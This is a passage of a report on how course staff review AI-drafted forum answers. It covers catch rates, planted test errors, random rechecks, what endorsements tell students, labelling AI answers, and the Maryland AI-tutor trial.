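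A third change is to show, above the draft, the system's guess about what the student wants, and have the reviewer confirm it before reading on. For the student who asked where the 1/2 came from, the line might read "The student wants one step of the printed solution explained." This would direct attention to the most common fault at EPFL, where answers were more often unsuitable than false. It would take almost no extra work there, because the system already assigns a category. The risk is that a reviewer accepts a plausible but wrong guess, and the draft then looks right because it fits that guess. This change is also untested.

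### Answering before reading the draft

A reviewer who works out an answer before reading the draft can compare the two. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this order in an experiment with 12 people who had teaching experience. Participants first scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without help. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each criterion, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the altered scores.

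Although participants had already formed a view and had been warned, they disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors, compared with 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

However, they seldom adopted those errors. They revised 21% of their scores for the criteria with planted errors, but only about a sixth of these revisions, roughly 11 of all 312 ratings (4%), moved towards the planted score. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment, who saw the suggestion along with the image, made errors far more often. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and Dong and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's scores first, so the size of any benefit from answering first is unknown.

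A TA who has the right answer in mind but doesn't notice that the draft conflicts with it will still approve the draft, and the student on the forum will receive the wrong answer. It might help if the TA typed a one-line answer and the review interface showed it next to the draft's conclusion.

Because answering first saves so little time, a course could reserve it for hard conceptual questions and drafts that a judge has flagged. The AI is also sometimes right when the reviewer is wrong. In one video about cell division, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 participants accepted this at first, but the AI identified the mistake.

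### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Course staff who adopt any of these measures will want to know whether reviewers now catch more errors, but the forum's log doesn't show this. Airport security tests its screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for people who oversee AI agents.

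On a forum, an instructor could plant errors by taking a sound draft, changing a sign or swapping a theorem's condition and conclusion, and putting it in the review queue. If the TA corrects the error, the system records a catch. If the TA approves the draft, the system holds it back and shows the TA what was wrong. This is safe only when review comes before release. At EPFL, students see answers before review, so planting errors would mean deliberately showing them false mathematics.

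A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If TAs catch 15 of 30, the true rate is probably between a third and two-thirds. That is enough to distinguish careful checking from almost none, but not to detect an improvement from 50% to 60%.

The result also depends on which errors the instructor plants. Dong and colleagues' participants caught large errors almost twice as often as small ones, so a course could get a misleadingly high catch rate by planting obvious mistakes. The best source is probably errors the model made in past drafts that staff have already corrected. Someone should still check that each planted error is actually wrong. Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of their 34 errors because they weren't clear enough.

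Planted errors may improve checking as well as measure it, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. If 2% of 1,140 drafts are wrong, adding 30 planted ones raises the share to 4.5%. TAs should know that some errors are planted, both in fairness to them and because a TA who expects some errors has a reason to look. Researchers have planted errors in mammogram ratings and in scores for teaching videos, but apparently not yet in the drafts that TAs review on a forum.

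### Rechecking approved answers

The other way to find missed errors is to have a second person check a random sample of the answers that reviewers approved. This uses real errors, and it works whether review comes before or after release.

Small samples can't show that errors are very rare. If a share *p* of approved answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* rechecks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with finding none, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

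(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is about 3/*n*, the rule Lijo uses. The EPFL instructor had endorsed roughly 150 answers unchanged by late November 2025. If a colleague had rechecked all of them and found nothing wrong, EPFL could have concluded only that fewer than 2% of future endorsed answers would be wrong. To conclude that fewer than 0.5% would be wrong, a course needs about 600 rechecks without an error.

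This assumes that the second reader finds every error. If they find only a share *s* of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(*ns*). A second reader who catches half the errors could show only that fewer than 4% of EPFL's endorsed answers were wrong. Second readers should work out their own answer first and shouldn't see who approved the original.

When rechecks find errors, they also give an estimate of the catch rate. In the hypothetical course, reviewers approved 881 drafts and corrected 52 wrong ones. Suppose a perfect second reader finds 9 errors in a random 150 of the approved answers. That suggests about 53 errors among all 881, so reviewers caught 52 of about 105, or about half. Allowing for chance, the catch rate could be between about 35% and 68%. The calculation requires knowing whether reviewers changed each draft because it was wrong or for some other reason, which forum logs usually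 don't record. A tick box on the review screen could record this.

At five minutes each, 150 rechecks take 12.5 hours, or 75 minutes for each of ten TAs over a term. A course can get more from those hours by sampling some types of answer more heavily, such as replies to photographs and hard conceptual questions. It needs to pick at random within each type and adjust for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate. The sample should still include some answers that nobody expects to be wrong, because reviewers will have read those least carefully.

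## What students take from a checked answer

Staff can estimate how many errors got past review by rechecking a sample of approved answers. Students can see only whether an answer has a mark beside it, and must use that to decide how far to rely on the answer.

### What an endorsement is worth

In the hypothetical course, 51 of the 881 drafts that reviewers approve are wrong, so an endorsed answer still has a 5.8% chance of being wrong. If *q* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of sound drafts that reviewers edit or remove anyway, then

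P(wrong | endorsed) = *q*(1 − *c*) / [*q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)]

The table uses *q* = 9% and *f* = 20%.

| Catch rate | Chance that an endorsed answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 75% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 1.2% |

At a catch rate of 20%, reviewers change wrong drafts no more often than sound ones, so their endorsement is not evidence that an answer is correct. Students can't know their course's catch rate. The Toronto student who used the forum to get the correct answer "for sure" would presumably treat any endorsement as a guarantee.

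The meaning of a missing endorsement depends on how the course reviews answers. At EPFL, the instructor acted on every answer, so an unmarked answer was one the instructor had not yet checked, and the instructor later deleted nearly half of these. In Harvard's CS50, a missing endorsement meant little, because staff could leave good answers unmarked. A course can remove this ambiguity by having reviewers act on every answer and telling students that they do.

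### The EPFL survey

Barghorn and colleagues asked EPFL's calculus students how they used the model's answers. Of the 610 students in the class, 186 completed the survey, and the analysis covers the 105 who had asked at least one question about course content. Of those 105, 77% posted only occasionally.

One survey item read "I trust the model's answers without double-checking them." Of the 105 students, 39% agreed, 31.5% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The item doesn't distinguish answers the instructor had endorsed from those still waiting for review. A student who agreed might have been relying on the instructor's check, which is reasonable, or on the model alone, which is risky. The forum's records could help by showing how many students returned to a thread after the instructor had reviewed the answer.

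Of the 54 students who also wrote comments, 16 (about 30%) liked getting a quick answer that the instructor later confirmed. Barghorn and colleagues conclude that oversight increased students' trust. That is plausible, but every student in the course had the instructor's oversight, so there was no comparison group without it.

Some of the trust may have been in the model itself. One student wrote that because the model relied on the course website, it "never produces answers out of nowhere". The expert raters had judged about one in eight of its test answers incorrect.

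Students also rated the model's answers more favorably than instructors did. In the survey, 81% rated the match between the answers and their questions as good or excellent, and 72% found the answers helpful. The expert raters found a full match with the student's intent in only 44.7% of test answers. The two groups judged different answers, and students may have remembered mainly the ones that stayed on the forum. Still, instructors who relied on student satisfaction would probably miss many of the answers that the EPFL instructor thought unsuitable.

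Barghorn and colleagues warn that students' self-reports may exaggerate how often they check answers, in which case more than 39% relied on the model's answers without checking them. The analysis also excludes students who read the forum without posting, although they can see the same answers.

### How often learners spot errors

In the Kanpur lab, students voted each line of feedback up or down and rated the whole for accuracy, helpfulness and speed, without knowing whether an AI or a TA had written it. Ahmed and colleagues found that students were satisfied even with feedback that experts identified as hallucinated. Students also slightly preferred the AI's direct hints on the first problem, while the experts rated its question-style hints as more accurate and helpful. The groups were small, but the result is a reason not to use students' "likes" to find errors.

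In the statistics experiment at Stevens, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often, while non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots reported fewer. Errors reduced practice scores most among women and participants who knew little statistics. The full paper, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), adds that undetected errors harmed self-efficacy, or learners' belief in their own ability. A student who follows a wrong answer and then can't do the exercise may blame themselves.

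A more recent study at Duke University had almost the opposite result. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1 to multiple-choice physics questions, two right and two wrong. Students accepted the wrong solutions 7.9% of the time and rejected the right ones 21.1% of the time.

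The tasks explain much of the difference. The Duke students only had to judge whether each solution was correct, and they had all taken or were taking a relevant course. The Stevens participants had to notice errors while trying to learn new material. Forum users are closer to the Stevens participants, since they usually post because they don't understand something. The Duke students were also volunteers who had responded to flyers and emails, and two wrong solutions are too few to represent the errors a model makes.

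The Duke students' mistakes suggest that endorsement could also help students trust good answers. If students on the EPFL forum, where perhaps 12.7% of answers were incorrect, judged answers as the Duke students did, they would reject about 12 wrong answers and 18 good ones out of every 100. A trustworthy endorsement would let them use those 18 with confidence.

Asking the model again is a poor substitute for a human check. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each question 100 times. For both wrong solutions in their survey, the model chose the same wrong option in most trials. A student who asked it a second time would probably have taken the repeated error as confirmation.

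### Labelled answers and anonymous classmates

Students have good reason to want to know which answers came from a chatbot if those who trust it less notice more of its errors. EPFL labelled the model's answers, but at Auckland the instructor often published AIDA's answers as if an anonymous student had written them.

To justify this, Qiao and colleagues cite research on peer learning and social constructivism, the theory that people build understanding through exchanges with others. They also wanted to avoid students' common complaint that bots lack human intelligence and emotions. The university's ethics committee approved the arrangement.

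The disguise worked, but whether it helped is unclear. Qiao and colleagues interviewed the instructor but no students, and leave a comparison of student engagement with and without AIDA to future work.

Presenting an AI as an anonymous classmate also has drawbacks. Students who know that some anonymous posts come from an AI have reason to doubt all of them, including those from real students too shy to use their own names. Students also can't use what they learn about the model's weaknesses if they can't tell which answers it wrote. For example, someone who knows that AI often misreads photographs of handwriting can check an answer to a photographed question more carefully, but only if they know that an AI wrote it.

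Qiao and colleagues are right to care about peer discussion. EPFL's approach may discourage it, since classmates have less reason to answer a question that already has a reply. To encourage real discussion, a course could hold back the AI's answers to non-urgent questions for a few hours, then post them with a label such as "drafted by AI, checked by" and the reviewer's name. That seems better than having the AI imitate a classmate, which has untested benefits and hides information students could use.

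### Whether corrections teach the model's limits

Barghorn and colleagues argue that the instructor's checks help students become aware of the model's limitations. This would be a valuable side effect, since the same students use other chatbots that no instructor reviews. But the survey didn't ask students what they had learned about the model's mistakes, and it had no measurement from the start of term for comparison.

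The way the instructor handled bad answers probably made this lesson hard to learn. Students who asked questions had posted an average of 3.7 each by late November, and the instructor commented on 27.6% of answers, so the typical student got about one comment on the answers to their questions. These comments mostly added to an answer instead of correcting it, so few would have exposed a serious error.

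The instructor deleted the worst answers, so a student who browsed the forum in late November would have found the 315 or so AI answers that the instructor had kept and none of the roughly 254 deleted ones. The model would have looked much more reliable to that student than it was. Seeing the deleted answers might have made the student more careful with the next unreviewed one.

Experience with AI doesn't seem to teach this caution reliably either. At Duke, students who used AI more often were worse at judging the solutions (a correlation of −0.36). At Stevens, however, people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. Neither result shows cause and effect, and neither study looked at students who had regularly seen an expert correct a model.

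A course could test the claim by crossing out faulty answers in some class sections, with a sentence on what was wrong, and deleting them in others. A short quiz with a few wrong AI solutions, given at the start and end of term, would show which group had become better at spotting them.

### Accurate answers and learning

An approved answer can be correct and popular with students without helping them learn. In the Kanpur lab, experts preferred the replies of AI-assisted TAs, but students with unaided TAs finished the harder problem faster and in fewer attempts. The difference in attempts was statistically significant when compared with students whose TAs had direct hints from the AI (*p* = 0.012), though these groups had only 13 and 5 students. Final scores did not differ significantly.

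Ahmed and colleagues think the unaided TAs' short replies pointed students to the next step and sometimes gave the answer away, so finishing quickly doesn't prove that a student learned. The trial had no later test of whether students could solve a similar problem alone, which is what instructors would most want to know.

Accurate feedback can also leave out help that students could use again. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* examined feedback on a mock statistics exam and found that advice on how students could assess or monitor their own learning was by far the rarest kind. A TA who checks the feedback for errors would have no reason to add such advice.

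### The Maryland trial

The largest randomised trial that seems to count against this kind of help tested an AI assistant at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The courses included English, mathematics, biology and social science (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose 15 of the 30 to add the assistant to their classes.

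The assistant used GPT-4o and retrieved material that the instructor had selected from the course website. Instructors could choose a mode that gave direct answers or a tutoring mode that guided students towards them. The table shows the effects of access in standard deviations (SD), first for sections of the same course and then for all courses.

| Outcome | Sections of the same course | All courses |
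|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD | −0.29 SD (*P* < 0.10) |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 SD | Similar |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 SD | Similar |
| Page views | −0.37 SD | Similar |

A fall of 0.37 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for first-generation students (the first in their families to attend university) as for others. Participation included discussion posts, assignments and quizzes. In a survey, students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions.

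The evidence for lower grades is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. The all-courses estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and Liu and colleagues describe the same-course comparison as their clearest evidence. The abstract of the October working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the same-course estimate for grades, which is the larger of the two.

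The number of instructors also matters more than the number of students, because the researchers randomised instructors. If a tenth of the variation in grades came from differences between instructors, 2,379 students in 30 equal classes would provide about as much information as 270 students randomised individually. A gap of up to about 0.24 SD could then easily arise by chance. Comparing instructors of the same course reduces this problem but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

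The assistant's low use is the hardest result to explain. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the paper's own figures showing that only about 15% of students with access used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the assistant affected only its users, an average fall in grades of 0.29 SD would mean a fall of 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9 SD, among users, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. By the same calculation, users' participation would have fallen by about 6 SD, which isn't credible.

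Either chance and differences between instructors account for much of the result, or the assistant's introduction affected students who never opened it. For example, an official AI tool might have made students more comfortable using ChatGPT for their coursework, or instructors might have changed how they taught. The researchers say any interpretation has to consider the wider AI environment. Bartanen considers many of the paper's main claims unsupported at best. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that Maryland's provost said the study had produced no clear findings, and that the university has postponed a wider release.

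### What the trial implies for reviewed answers

The Maryland trial did not test instructor review. Instructors chose the course material and the assistant's mode, and could adapt their teaching to what students were asking, but Liu and colleagues describe no step in which staff checked individual answers. The assistant also answered students in private, so classmates and TAs could not correct its answers as they could on a forum. Only two instructors ended the term in tutoring mode, so the results mostly concern an assistant that gave direct answers.

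Liu and colleagues suggest that access to the assistant in the trial reduced students' engagement with existing learning activities. Checking answers for accuracy wouldn't address this, because engagement could fall even if every answer were correct. About 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. A student who reads an approved solution on a forum instead of attempting the exercise has the same problem.

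Forum users may be less likely to do this. The EPFL raters classed 24% of test questions as requests for verification, which students usually make after trying something themselves. Only 5% of surveyed students said they usually asked for complete solutions. However, the categories in the two studies differ, and students may not like to admit wanting a solution. A forum also lets staff see what the class is struggling with, which they may not see when students ask their questions in a private chat.

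Other trials show that AI help can improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) ran a randomized trial with 334 university students preparing for a test that rewarded good performance. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who first had to read on their own. This is evidence against the idea that students benefit from having to wait for a forum answer, though the trial covered a single study session rather than a semester.

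In a smaller comparison at UMass Amherst, economics students who could use AI with guidance were more engaged and confident than those in a section that banned it, but their exam scores were no different. The sections had 29 and 28 students, so only a large effect on scores would have been noticeable.

Whether help comes from an AI may matter less than what it leads students to do next. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues tested a chatbot that messaged students in large courses and did not use generative AI. It raised their final grades and made them more likely to use support such as tutoring. A forum reviewer could do something similar by ending an approved answer with a step for the student to try or a passage to read. A course could test this by adding such an ending to a random half of approved answers. A week later, it could give each student who had asked a question a similar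 problem to solve without help.
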